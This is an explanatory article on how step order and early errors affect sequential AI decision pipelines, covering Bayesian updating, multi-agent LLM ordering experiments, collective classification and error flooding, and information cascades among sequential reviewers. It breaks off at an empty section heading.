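# Order effects and error cascades in sequential AI decision pipelines

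## What it means for order to matter

Many AI systems reach a decision in steps. For example, a program built on a language model searches for documents, a second model reads them and answers a question, and a third reviews the answer. Such a system is a pipeline, a series of decision steps in which later steps receive the outputs of earlier ones. Pipelines have two characteristic weaknesses. The final answer can depend on the order of the steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Economists studied related problems in crowds of people, and engineers in chains of sensors, well before anyone chained language models together.

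Microsoft's *Sequential orchestration*, a training page for software developers, gives the example of a law firm. One agent (a model that can use tools and act on the results) picks a contract template, another adapts the clauses, another checks the draft against regulations, and the last rates the risk. Microsoft advises against this pattern when early agents may produce poor output and nothing stops later agents from building on it.

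For example, someone might ask a research agent how much revenue a company earned per employee last year. The agent searches the web, extracts a revenue figure, divides it by the number of employees and writes a short report. Each of these steps is a stage, whether a model, a tool or a person carries it out. A label is the answer a stage assigns to an item. In this example it is a figure, but it can also be a class, a rating or a verdict such as "approve". A handoff is the point where one stage passes its output to the next.

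Suppose the extraction stage picks up the previous year's revenue, $3.6 billion instead of $4.2 billion. The calculator divides correctly by 12,000 employees but returns $300,000 instead of $350,000. The writing stage then adds a paragraph on the company's falling productivity. This is an error cascade, a chain in which one wrong output causes further wrong outputs at later steps. Here it happened even though every later stage did its own job properly. An order effect, by contrast, is a change in the final labels caused only by changing the sequence of the same items, agents or evidence. The agent shows an order effect if it reports one figure when it opens the press release before the annual report and another when it opens them in the reverse order, whichever figure is right.

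### Three questions about sequence

Discussions of order tend to run three questions together.

Processing order is the sequence in which a pipeline's steps happen. An agent can open a press release first or last, and a cautious model in a committee can respond early or late. Each step produces a result that the next step starts from.

The order of documents within a prompt (the text that a model receives as input) is different from the order of decisions in a sequence. When two documents are in one prompt, the model answers only once, so there is no earlier decision for it to copy in a later one. The arrangement of the documents can still affect accuracy a great deal. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports gaps of at least 40 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements.

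We can study where errors enter a pipeline without reordering its stages. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems in full and mark the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. Because the sample includes only failed runs, we can use it to estimate where fatal errors begin, but not how often early errors are fatal.

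In practice, processing order and prompt position are often confounded, because most agent pipelines pass text from one model to the next, and the output of the agent that runs first also appears first in the next model's prompt. An experimenter can separate them by keeping the order in which the agents run and shuffling the transcript.

### When order cannot matter

Order makes no difference in one clear case, which is a useful baseline for examining how real pipelines depart from it.

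Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It works most simply on odds (a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1). Each new piece of evidence E multiplies the odds of a hypothesis H by a factor: the probability of seeing E if H is true, divided by the probability of seeing E if H is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, where wᵢ = log [P(Eᵢ | H) / P(Eᵢ | not H)]

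Each wᵢ is a weight of evidence, and the weights add when the pieces of evidence are statistically independent, as Good (2003) notes in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*. Independence here means that once we know whether H holds, knowing one piece doesn't help us predict another.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives an example with three pieces of evidence worth −1, +2 and +1 bits, where +1 bit doubles the odds and −1 bit halves them. If the research agent starts with even odds that the figure it found is last year's revenue, an ambiguous footnote could count −1, a column heading +2 and a matching news report +1. In that order, the running total is −1, +1, +2. If the heading comes first and the footnote last, it is +2, +3, +2. The agent would hold different views along the way, but all six possible orders end at +2 bits, or odds of 4 to 1.

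Evidence that is not independent can make a pipeline's result wrong without making it depend on order. If the news report merely copied the company's own document, adding its full weight counts the same evidence twice, which makes the total too high by the same amount in every sequence.

Engineers can design a system so that the order of its inputs does not affect the result. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) describes a memory for agents that consult several sources. The memory stores running sums computed from verified observations, and the agent derives its estimate from these sums. Because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, the estimate does not depend on the order of the observations. This guarantee applies only to a fixed set of observations, so order can matter again if early observations change what the agent collects later.

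### How order gets in

In what engineers call a tandem network, each stage passes on its verdict but not its evidence. *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (2014) analyses a version in which each decision-maker after the first has only its own observation and the decision of its immediate predecessor.

Suppose the research agent's three pieces of evidence are split across three stages, one piece each, and each stage treats the verdict it receives as 85% reliable, which is worth about 2.5 bits. If the stage with the footnote goes first, it reports "not last year's revenue". A next stage with the column heading adds +2 to the incoming −2.5, gets −0.5, and also reports "not". The news report is also too weak to reverse the verdict. If the heading or the news report comes first, the chain ends on "yes". So four of the six possible orders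 end on "yes" and two on "not", although the same evidence gave +2 bits in every order when the stages shared it in full.

Early commitment produces the same split without any verdicts. If a single stage reads the pieces of evidence one by one and stops as soon as the total reaches one bit in either direction, the first piece it reads determines its decision.

Third, order can matter because an early output changes what later stages receive. If the agent mistakes the company for another firm with the same name, its next search returns that firm's documents. The later stages then add up different terms, so the argument from addition no longer applies.

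Order can also matter because of the form of the message. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) proves that its own updating rule is order-invariant and notes that a well-known alternative, Jeffrey's rule, is not in general. Ordinary updating takes a piece of evidence as input, while Jeffrey's rule takes a new probability for some event. A handoff that overwrites the earlier judgement always favours the last message. For example, a stage that receives "set this to 70%" and then "set this to 40%" finishes at 40%, but it finishes at 70% if the messages are swapped.

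Language models sit somewhere between adding and overwriting. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's initial leaning survives when a message proposes an answer. For a Bayesian all of it survives, a weight of 1. In nine models doing arithmetic the weight w lay between 0.20 and 0.65. If the same discount applies again at the next message, then after two messages of strength m₁ and m₂

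log-odds after = w² × (log-odds before) + w × m₁ + m₂

With w = 0.4, no initial leaning, and two messages of strength 2 that pull in opposite directions, the model ends 1.2 units in favour of the later message. When Kawada and Kellis presented pairs of messages in both orders, the later one also weighed more, but the effect was smaller, between 0.08 and 0.44 per unit of difference in strength, compared with the 0.6 that w = 0.4 would imply.

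I don't think that establishes a general law of recency, because *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports the reverse in four models.

Ordinary training does little to discourage order effects. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that the training score covers only the sequences a model sees, so it does not directly penalise different answers under orderings absent from training. Targeted training can help, at least in a narrow setting. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) reports that models tuned to imitate a Bayesian assistant pass a test with shuffled evidence.

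### The arithmetic of long chains

If each stage of a pipeline is independently right 95% of the time, the chance that all n stages are right is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.60 for 10 stages and 0.36 for 20. Even at 99% per stage, the chance falls below one half at 69 stages.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states the formula as a proposition with two conditions: stages fail independently, and the final answer is right if and only if every stage is right. The "only if" assumes that every stage is necessary and that no later stage recovers from an earlier error.

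Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task explained how agents performed on one suite of research-engineering tasks. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord leaves open whether this holds for other suites.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian et al., 2026) found that models passed chains of subtasks more often than their pass rates on the separate subtasks would predict. It tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks, each of which required calls to a simulated web service. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when they were given separately. Multiplying that rate across 20 subtasks predicts a pass rate of about 35% for the whole chain, but the model passed 72.7%. Across all the models, on the chains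 that at least some of them could pass, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

Wan and colleagues offer two explanations, each of which contradicts an assumption. First, the grader checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so not every stage was necessary. Second, success ran in streaks, since a model that handled the early part of a simulated world tended to handle the rest. To illustrate the effect of streaks, suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.56. The benchmark does not show how much of the real gap comes from lenient grading and how much from streaks.

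By the same formula, an even chance of completing a million steps without an error requires an error rate per step below about one in 1.4 million. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports an error-free run of that length. Its method splits the task into small pieces for separate model calls and raises the reliability of each step until the whole run is likely to succeed. So 0.95ⁿ is best treated as a baseline for cases where nobody does anything about errors and they do not cluster.

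The formula gives the same product in any order, even if the stages have different reliabilities, say 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80. Errors can therefore make a long chain unreliable when the order of its stages has no effect. Order affects the product only when a stage's reliability depends on what came before it.

### Measuring an order effect

A permutation test checks whether order matters by running the pipeline on the same set of items in several different orders, while keeping the models, instructions, evidence and settings fixed. The result is the flip rate, the share of final labels that change.

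A raw flip rate overstates the effect of order, because language models often give different answers to the same input. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, deal with this by subtraction. They ran each question in six orders and counted a flip if the six answers were not all the same. For a subset of models and tests they also ran one order six times and counted flips in the same way. The estimate is

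excess due to order = flip rate across orders − flip rate across repeats of one order

Researchers have measured order effects by shuffling material within a single prompt, and the same procedure applies directly to agents. In one such test, on medical questions, Google's Gemini-Flash 3 gave differing answers on 21% of items when the order varied and on 15% when the same order was repeated. Reporting only the 21% would attribute a good deal of random variation to order. Both counts need the same number of runs, since more runs give more chances to disagree. If each run differs from the usual answer 3% of the time, six runs in the same order will disagree on about one item in six.

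Averages are a poor substitute for the flip rate. In *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), changing the prompting method made a Llama model's accuracy far more even across answer positions but reduced its flip rate only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

The difference between two average approval rates sets a minimum on how many individual decisions changed. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) put 5,760 invented loan applications through four agents: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. They tried all 24 speaking orders. Depending on the order, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4% with a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) in every role, and from 71.5% to 93.2% with a 70-billion-parameter model. (These figures come from the paper's results table; its main text gives narrower ranges in places.)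 Between the two extreme orders, at least 59% of the small model's decisions and at least 21% of the large one's must have changed. Bajaj and colleagues report no repeats of the same order, so we can't tell how many decisions would change by chance alone. But random variation largely cancels out over 5,760 cases and could hardly move an approval rate by 20 points.

The design cannot separate the effect of speaking early from the effect of having the last word. The final agent in each chain made the binding decision, so every reshuffle that moved the last agent also changed who decided. Other experiments suggest that who decides matters a lot. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, chained three models that each passed on only a one-letter answer. On programming questions, the chain scored 99.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro last and 71.7%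 in the reverse order, with GPT-4o last. Working alone, Gemini scored 99.2% and GPT-4o 69.3%, so the chain did about as well as its final model. When the models used a structured handoff instead of a single letter, both orders scored 99.2%.

*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) reports results for all six orders of three models that each saw part of the earlier work. Accuracy across these orders ranged from 48% to 78% on a general-knowledge test and from 66% to 95% on school mathematics. On each test, the two worst orders ended with the smallest model. Swapping the first two models while keeping the last one fixed changed accuracy by 0 to 8 points.

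## Labels that depend on neighbouring labels: collective classification

Order can also matter within a single stage that labels many linked items, because each item's label is evidence about the others. Suppose a program sorts research papers by topic. If a paper's text is ambiguous but it mostly cites papers about databases, it is probably about databases too. However, the program must also work out the cited papers' topics, and this paper is part of the evidence about them.

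Collective classification means labelling linked items jointly, so that the label of one can inform the labels of its neighbours. Researchers developed the methods below mainly in the 2000s, for citation networks, web pages and social networks. Most of these methods rely on the fact that linked items tend to share a label, but other patterns can also help. For example, McDowell, Gupta and Aha mention university websites where professors' pages link mostly to students' pages (*Cautious Collective Classification*, 2009).

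These methods are now mostly out of use, but they are still useful for studying order effects and error cascades because the rule by which one label influences another is explicit and researchers can compare every predicted label with the correct one.

### The algorithm step by step

Iterative classification is the simplest of these methods. It uses two classifiers, both trained on items with known labels. One looks only at an item's own attributes, such as the words in a paper. The other also looks at the labels of the item's neighbours. The program then works as follows:

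1. Give every item a first label based on its own attributes alone.
2. Put the items in a visiting order.
3. At each item, count the current labels of its neighbours (say, two "databases" and one "machine learning") and assign the label that the second classifier now finds most probable.
4. Repeat the pass until no label changes or the program reaches a maximum number of passes.

The counts are there because items have different numbers of neighbours, while an ordinary classifier needs an input of fixed length.

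McDowell and colleagues illustrate the process with four linked web pages, each belonging to a professor or a student. The words on one page suggest that it is a professor's, but its neighbours are one professor and two students, so the program relabels it "student". That page is the only neighbour of a second page, whose count of neighbouring labels changes from one professor to one student even though the second page itself is unchanged.

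In 2003, Lu and Getoor, in *Link-based Classification*, built a version that keeps the two kinds of evidence apart until the end. It chooses the label c with the largest product

P(c | own attributes) × P(c | neighbours' labels)

Using the links improved accuracy on all three data sets. On Cora, a collection of machine-learning papers with seven topics, accuracy rose from 67.4% with the text alone to 75.8% with counts of neighbours' labels. On CiteSeer, another collection of papers, it rose from 60.7% to 67.9%. On WebKB, a set of university web pages, it rose only from 86.2% to 87.7%.

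### Two items that disagree

Two items are enough to produce an order effect. Call them A and B, and suppose that they are linked. A's own evidence is worth +1, so its first label is +. B's own evidence is worth −1, so its first label is −. Each item weighs its neighbour's label twice as heavily as its own evidence:

score = own evidence + 2 × neighbour's label

Here a + label counts as +1 and a − label as −1, and an item takes the sign of its score.

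If the program visits A first, A's score is 1 − 2 = −1, so A becomes −. B's score is then −1 − 2 = −3, so B stays −. Another pass changes nothing, and both items end on −. If the program visits B first, B's score is −1 + 2 = +1, so B becomes +. A's score is then +3, and both items end on +.

If the program updates both labels at once, A changes to B's − and B changes to A's +. They swap back on the next round and keep swapping forever.

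Here, the item visited first changes its label and the item visited second keeps its own, because each neighbour's label outweighs the item's own evidence. With a neighbour weight of 0.5 instead of 2, both items would keep their initial labels, whichever was visited first.

Accuracy would not show this order effect. If A's true label is + and B's is −, each order gets exactly one item right, so accuracy is 50% in both orders, but the flip rate is 100%.

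### Tests of visiting order

Iterative classification has a reputation for being fairly robust to simple changes in visiting order. Much of the evidence comes from Lu and Getoor, who compared several orders on their three data sets. One was random. Others used increasing or decreasing link diversity, the number of different labels among an item's neighbours. The reasoning was that items whose neighbours agree are easier to label, so labelling them first might help. The last order visited items in decreasing order of the probability of their predicted labels. Lu and Getoor note that Neville and Jensen had earlier reported better accuracy with this order.

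The final test errors had a standard deviation of about 0.001 across orders, a tenth of a percentage point. Random order did best on Cora and WebKB, and the confidence order did best on CiteSeer, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Order did affect speed. On CiteSeer, starting with items with low link diversity produced a stable result sooner than leaving them until last, and random order was fastest at the start.

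The results for the confidence order are less favourable in a workshop version of the study, Lu and Getoor's *Link-based Text Classification*. The six link-diversity orders again differ very little. In the model that recorded only whether each label occurred among the neighbours, they gave error rates of 35.8% to 36.2% on CiteSeer and 15.3% to 15.7% on WebKB. The confidence order gave 41.5% and 19.2%, which is worse than using the text alone (38.8% and 15.9%). On Cora, the confidence order made no difference in this model, but it raised the error rate by about 2.5 percentage points in the model that used counts.

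It isn't clear why the two versions disagree about CiteSeer. The workshop version describes a collection of about 7,000 papers and the conference version describes one of about 3,600, which may be part of the reason. Together, the two versions are good evidence that link-diversity orders hardly affect accuracy, and weaker evidence that no order affects it much.

Neither version reports a flip rate. Two orders with 36% error rates could give different labels to up to 72% of the items, if no item were wrong under both. The real figure is probably far lower, since many items have clear text and neighbours that agree with it, but the error rates alone aren't enough to calculate it.

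Two properties of the algorithm should also dampen order effects. Every item has a label before the first visit, so the order determines only whether the algorithm updates an item using its neighbours' old labels or their updated ones. The algorithm also makes several passes, so it can revise an early change. A pipeline that handles each item only once has neither property.

### Trusting confident labels first

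A program can choose which items to visit first and which labels to accept as correct first, and these two choices can have opposite effects.

The example shows this if A's own evidence is raised from +1 to +1.5 and B's stays at −1, which makes A the more reliable item. If the program visits the most confident item first, A's score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so A switches to the label of the less reliable B, and both end on −. If the program instead ignores B's label until it has reconsidered B, A stays + on its own evidence, and B's score is −1 + 2 = +1, so B becomes +. Both then end on +, whichever item the program visits first. This may help explain the poor results for the confidence order in the workshop version, although Lu and Getoor did not test the explanation.

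McDowell and colleagues call the practice of giving less influence to uncertain labels cautious inference. Their cautious version of iterative classification starts with first labels from each item's own attributes and records the probability of each label as its confidence. It then runs a series of rounds, numbered h = 0 to n. In round h it uses only the

m = (number of unlabelled items) × h / n

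most confident predictions, along with any labels known in advance. It treats the other predictions as missing when it counts neighbours' labels. It then relabels every item, including those whose labels it ignored, and ranks their confidence again.

With n = 10, the program uses none of its own predictions in round 0, the top 10% in round 1, the top 20% in round 2, and all of them in the last round. A label that the program uses in one round can change or drop out in the next. This version has no visiting order, because the program computes all the counts before it changes any label. As a result, labels can swap back and forth, as in the two-item example.

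The experiments compared ten algorithms from four families, each with at least one cautious and one incautious member. Each artificial network had 250 items and five possible labels, and the researchers ran 25 trials for each combination of settings. They varied how often linked items shared a label, how informative the items' own attributes were, how dense the links were, and what share of the labels they supplied in advance. They also used five real data sets: three collections of papers, one of web pages and one of terrorist incidents.

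The table gives accuracy in percent when the program had no labels in advance. Each cell lists the incautious version first and the cautious version second.

| Data | Iterative classification | Gibbs sampling | Loopy belief propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, default settings | 72.3 → 78.9 | 71.8 → 81.8 | 73.9 → 77.8 |
| Artificial, weak attributes | 47.7 → 58.2 | 46.7 → 60.6 | 45.5 → 55.7 |
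| Artificial, dense links | 77.0 → 80.6 | 76.4 → 80.8 | 54.3 → 69.7 |
| Real, few attributes | 54.5 → 56.8 | 55.5 → 53.5 | 46.0 → 49.9 |
| Real, 100 attributes | 65.7 → 68.6 | 66.5 → 67.0 | 63.5 → 65.2 |

Gibbs sampling draws each item's label at random according to its current probabilities, over many rounds, and counts how often each label came up. An uncertain label therefore keeps changing and influences its neighbours less consistently. Loopy belief propagation passes probabilities along the links between items. The incautious version of each method uses only the most likely label.

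McDowell and colleagues conclude that the degree of caution usually mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The default artificial data support this well, since all three cautious methods beat all three incautious ones. The real data support it less strongly, because the gains are mostly two to four points and Gibbs sampling with few attributes did worse than its incautious version. McDowell and colleagues attribute Gibbs sampling's poor performance on two of the data sets to very well-connected items, which can push the estimated probabilities to extremes.

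Caution helped most where a wrong label could do the most damage. When 10% of the labels were known in advance, the gain was 4 or 5 points if linked items had a moderate tendency to share labels, and 9 to 12 points if that tendency was strong. The gain reached about 20 points when the items' own attributes were very weak predictors of their labels. When half the labels were known, the gain was small, because most items had some neighbours whose labels were certain.

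The effect of caution also depends on the number of neighbours. On CiteSeer, caution improved accuracy by 20.5 points for items with three to five links but reduced it by 8.3 points for items with 11 to 20. On Cora, it gained 10.9 points for the first group and lost 4.8 for the second. One wrong label among 20 neighbours hardly changes the count, so ignoring uncertain labels discards useful information and gives little protection against errors. The sizes of the losses are uncertain because these breakdowns come from a few test sets per collection and well-connected items were relatively rare.

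The same study also adjusted the classifiers' training, because a classifier trained on true neighbour labels tends to rely too heavily on predicted ones.

### Passing labels or probabilities

Hard-labelling methods pass only the chosen label from one round to the next, while soft-labelling methods pass a probability for every possible label. With hard labels, a prediction made with 51% confidence influences a neighbour as much as one made with 99% confidence.

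Soft labels can remove the order effect in the original two-item example, where the evidence was +1 and −1. Treat each score as log-odds (natural logarithms this time), and let the neighbour contribute in proportion to its confidence:

score = own evidence + 2 × [P(neighbour is +) − P(neighbour is −)]

On its own evidence, A has a 73% chance of being + and B has a 73% chance of being −. When the program repeatedly updates each probability using the other, A settles at about 62% for + and B at about 62% for −. The final values are the same whether the program starts with A, starts with B or updates them together.

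This works only if the link is weak enough. If we double the neighbour weight to 4, the order effect returns. When A is visited first, both items end up labelled −, with probabilities of about 95% and 99%. When B is visited first, both end up labelled +. The items reinforce each other until their probabilities are nearly as extreme as hard labels.

Soft methods can be designed to reduce such feedback. In loopy belief propagation, the message from A to B leaves out whatever B last sent to A, so B's own estimate does not come straight back to it as new evidence. That estimate can still return by a longer route if the network contains loops. Another method that McDowell and colleagues tested averages the neighbours' probabilities and mixes the result with the item's previous value. The weight on the new value shrinks by 1% each round, to about 37% after 100 rounds, which damps any swapping.

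The evidence on whether soft labels are safer is mixed. In every row of the table, loopy belief propagation does better with probabilities than with hard labels. But on the dense artificial networks, even its soft version (69.7%) does worse than incautious iterative classification (77.0%). Soft labels help to the extent that the probabilities accurately reflect uncertainty.

### Flooding

A wrong label can spread well beyond its neighbours. Bilgic and Getoor (2009), in *Reflect and Correct*, describe an island of positive items in a sea of negative ones. If the program gives too much weight to the labels of each item's neighbours, the negative labels can spread across the island until every item on it is mislabelled. They call this flooding. The errors cascade through links between items instead of along a chain of stages, and in extreme cases one label covers most of the network.

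To measure flooding, they ran each classifier in two ways. In one, the classifier labelled every item with its neighbours' true labels in view. In the other, it had to use its own predictions for the neighbours, as it would in practice. The measure is the difference:

flood percentage = accuracy with true neighbour labels − accuracy with predicted neighbour labels

This includes all the harm from wrong neighbour labels, even when a mistake affects one neighbour and spreads no further. The flood percentage is therefore better read as the total harm from spreading errors than as the size of any particular flood.

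The experiments used ten pairs of artificial networks, each with 2,000 items, five labels and 20 attributes per item. Bilgic and Getoor set the noise in the attributes so that a classifier using them alone would be right about 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. They also varied how strongly linked items shared labels.

Flooding increased as the attributes became noisier. Noise makes a first mistake more likely and makes the classifier depend more on neighbours. It also leaves fewer items with enough evidence of their own to stop a wrong label from spreading. Collective classification is useful because linked items tend to share labels, but a stronger tendency to do so made flooding worse when attributes were noisy and made little difference when they were clear.

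Bilgic and Getoor compared iterative classification with a Markov random field, a model that assigns a probability to every possible labelling of the whole network. They ran this model with loopy belief propagation. The Markov random field flooded more than iterative classification on the artificial networks and much more on the real ones. Its flood percentage was 43 points on Cora, against 11 for iterative classification, and 35 on CiteSeer, against 6.

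Here the method that passed probabilities degraded more than the one that passed hard labels. Bilgic and Getoor found that linked items had reinforced each other's predictions until most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as happened with A and B at the higher neighbour weight.

Bilgic and Getoor's setup made flooding easier than in many earlier tests. They trained on one third of each collection, tested on the other two thirds, and removed the links between the two parts, so no test item had a neighbour with a known label. They argue that this is more realistic because people usually know only a small share of the labels. There would probably be less flooding in a network with known labels scattered through it.

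### Buying a few correct labels

An expert could stop a flood by supplying some correct labels while the classifier is running. This method, called active inference, uses the new labels to correct the current results of a trained model, unlike the better-known active learning, which uses them to train a model.

Labels cost money or time, so the program has to choose which ones to buy. Ideally it would find the set A that minimises

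cost of buying the labels in A + expected cost of the errors that remain

This is impractical because there are about 22 million billion ways to choose 10 items from 200. The expert's answers are also unknown in advance. With five possible labels, each set of 10 has nearly 10 million possible combinations of answers, and each combination changes the predictions for the rest of the network. Krause and Guestrin, whose proofs Bilgic and Getoor cite, showed that the problem is intractable even on certain networks without loops. Networks of citations or friendships are at least as hard.

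Bilgic and Getoor's practical method, reflect and correct, uses three warning signs to identify items that the classifier has probably got wrong.

- Disagreement with the item's own evidence. If the classifier has given the item label y, this is 1 − P(y | own attributes). If a paper's text gives "databases" only a 10% chance and the classifier chose "databases" anyway, the value is 0.9.
- Trouble nearby. This is the average of the same disagreement score over the item's neighbours.
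- An overused label. This is (share of items given label y − expected share) / (1 − expected share). If about 20% of papers should be about databases but the classifier gave that label to 60%, the value is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

A second classifier uses the three signs to estimate the probability that an item's label is wrong. To train it, Bilgic and Getoor hid the known labels in a network, ran the collective classifier and recorded which items it mislabelled. If it mislabelled 25% of the training items, for example, they treated the 25% of test items with the highest predicted chance of error as suspect.

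The program doesn't simply buy the label most likely to be wrong, because that item might have no neighbours. It ranks the candidates by

utility = 0 if the item is not suspect; otherwise 1 + number of suspect neighbours

An isolated item with a 99% chance of error has a utility of 1. A suspect item in the middle of a flooded region, with six suspect neighbours, has a utility of 7. The program acquires the label of the item with the highest utility, reruns the collective classifier with that label fixed, and repeats until it has used up its budget.

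Bilgic and Getoor compared this method with five others while acquiring between 5% and 30% of the labels. One chose items at random, and another chose those with the most links. A third divided the network into clusters and acquired the label at the centre of each. A fourth borrowed a model from viral marketing, treating a correct label like a product that spreads through recommendations. The fifth estimated how much each label would reduce the expected loss from errors and acquired the best one at each step.

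Reflect and correct was significantly better than the alternatives on the large artificial networks when attributes were clear or moderately noisy. When attributes were very noisy, it still performed best with the Markov random field at nearly every budget. With iterative classification, however, it did only about as well as the best alternative, and slightly worse than the clustering method where linked items were most alike. This weaker result is unsurprising because two of its three warning signs rely on the items' own attributes.

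On Cora and CiteSeer it again did best, but for iterative classification it needed the stronger of two text classifiers to compute the warning signs. For the Markov random field, the weaker one was nearly always enough. Apparently a weak text classifier can detect large floods, but scattered errors require a better one.

The step-by-step estimate of expected cost, which looks closest to the ideal calculation, did worse than random choice for the Markov random field. It relied on the model's probabilities, which were too extreme to show which labels were in doubt. It was also slow, taking about 38 minutes to acquire 30% of the labels on a network of 200 items, compared with 4 seconds for reflect and correct.

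With iterative classification on CiteSeer, buying labels for the best-connected items always gave lower accuracy than buying none. Bilgic and Getoor measured accuracy only on the items whose labels they had not bought, and the predictions for well-connected items tended to be right already. If 30 of 100 predictions are wrong and we buy labels for 20 items that were predicted correctly, the error rate on the rest rises from 30% to 37.5%, though no prediction has become worse. The drop in accuracy is partly an effect of the scoring, but money spent on labels that were already predicted correctly was still wasted.

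These results all assume that a bought label is always correct and that every label costs the same. An expert's mistakes would add a further risk, because the program treats a bought label as certain and uses it to predict the neighbours' labels.

### Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks have since replaced iterative classification as the usual tool for labelling linked items. A typical network represents each item as a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list for every item by combining the item's previous list with a sum or average of its neighbours' previous lists.

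All the items update in parallel, so there is no visiting order to choose. A sum or average is also the same whatever order the program reads the neighbours in. Because the network has a fixed number of layers, two items can't keep swapping labels forever.

Errors can still spread if the network learns from its own predictions. When people have labelled only a few items, it is common to train the network on those, use it to label the rest, and add its most confident answers to the training data as pseudo-labels. This resembles cautious inference, except that the accepted labels change the model as well as the predictions for neighbouring items.

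Suppose people have labelled 100 items and the network adds 900 pseudo-labels, 90% of them correct. The training data now contain 90 wrong labels, almost as many as the human labels. Nearby correct labels may outweigh these errors if they are scattered, but if they are clustered in one linked region, the retrained network can learn the mistake as a pattern and repeat it with more confidence. A stricter confidence threshold removes few of these clustered errors, because the network is already confident about them.

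## Copying earlier decisions: information cascades

A program that labels linked items can revise its earlier labels, but many sequences don't allow revision. For example, each reviewer of a loan application may give one verdict, which later reviewers see before giving their own. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that even perfectly rational people can converge on the same wrong decision under these conditions.

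They called the cause an informational cascade, now usually called an information cascade. In a cascade, each newcomer does best to copy earlier decisions whatever its private signal, which is the evidence it holds independently of those decisions. Since the newcomer would choose the same way with any signal, its choice adds no information. In one of their examples, two journals have rejected a paper, and a referee at a third journal who knows about the rejections becomes more likely to reject it too.

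Herding is a broader term than information cascade. It means that decision-makers converge on the same choice because later ones follow earlier ones. People may herd because they fear punishment, because a product is more useful when others have it, or because they like to fit in. An information cascade requires only that people want to be right and learn from each other's choices.

In the same year, Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in which people choose from a continuous range of options. The version below has two options, which makes the arithmetic easier.

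### One reviewer at a time

Suppose a loan is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each reviewer gets one private signal that is right with probability p, which is above one half and the same for everyone. The signals are independent given whether the loan is sound. Each reviewer knows the order of the reviews and sees every earlier verdict, but none of the earlier signals. With p = 0.7, a signal multiplies the odds of the conclusion it supports by 7/3, or about 2.3.

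Reviewer 1 has only a private signal and follows it, so anyone who sees the verdict can work out the signal.

Reviewer 2 sees that verdict and also has a signal. If the two agree, reviewer 2 gives the same verdict. If they disagree, they cancel out and the odds are even again. In this model, reviewers break ties by following their own signal, so reviewer 2's verdict also reveals their own signal.

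If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel, and reviewer 3 is in the same position as reviewer 1. If both were "approve", the odds that the loan is sound are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1. A private signal against the loan would reduce those odds only to 7 to 3. Reviewer 3 therefore starts a cascade by approving whatever the signal is.

Reviewer 3 would have approved regardless of its private signal, so its approval gives reviewer 4 no new evidence. Like reviewer 3, reviewer 4 has only two informative verdicts and one private signal, so its best choice is also to approve. The same is true for every later reviewer.

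Copying starts as soon as one verdict leads by two. To find how often the resulting herd is right, take the reviewers in pairs. Both signals in a pair are right with probability p², which starts a correct herd. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², which starts a wrong one. Otherwise they cancel and the next pair begins afresh. This gives

P(herd is right) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.7, the probability that a herd is correct is 0.49 / 0.58, or 0.84. The first pair of reviewers starts a herd 58% of the time, and the chance that no herd has started after ten reviewers is 1.3%. On average, a herd begins after 3.4 signals, and in this model later signals have no effect on decisions.

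Bikhchandani and colleagues used a different rule, in which an undecided person flips a coin. Reviewer 2's approval then might not reflect a favourable signal, but it still creates a lead of two. Herds start sooner under this rule and are right less often:

P(herd is right) = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The table compares both rules with a majority vote among 11 people who decide independently.

| Accuracy of one signal | Herd, ties by coin | Herd, ties by own signal | Majority of 11 |
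|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 75% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each reviewer alone is right 70% of the time, a herd of any length is right 84% of the time, about as often as a majority vote of five independent reviewers. Adding a thousand reviewers would make the majority vote almost certain to be right, but it wouldn't make the herd more accurate.

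In the model, the order of decisions also affects the outcome. Suppose 8 of 11 reviewers have correct signals and 3 have wrong ones, so a majority vote gets the right answer. If they decide in sequence, 1 in 15 possible orders leads them to herd on the wrong answer. With 7 correct signals and 4 wrong ones, the share is about 1 in 6. With 6 and 5, it is 1 in 3.

### Passing verdicts instead of evidence

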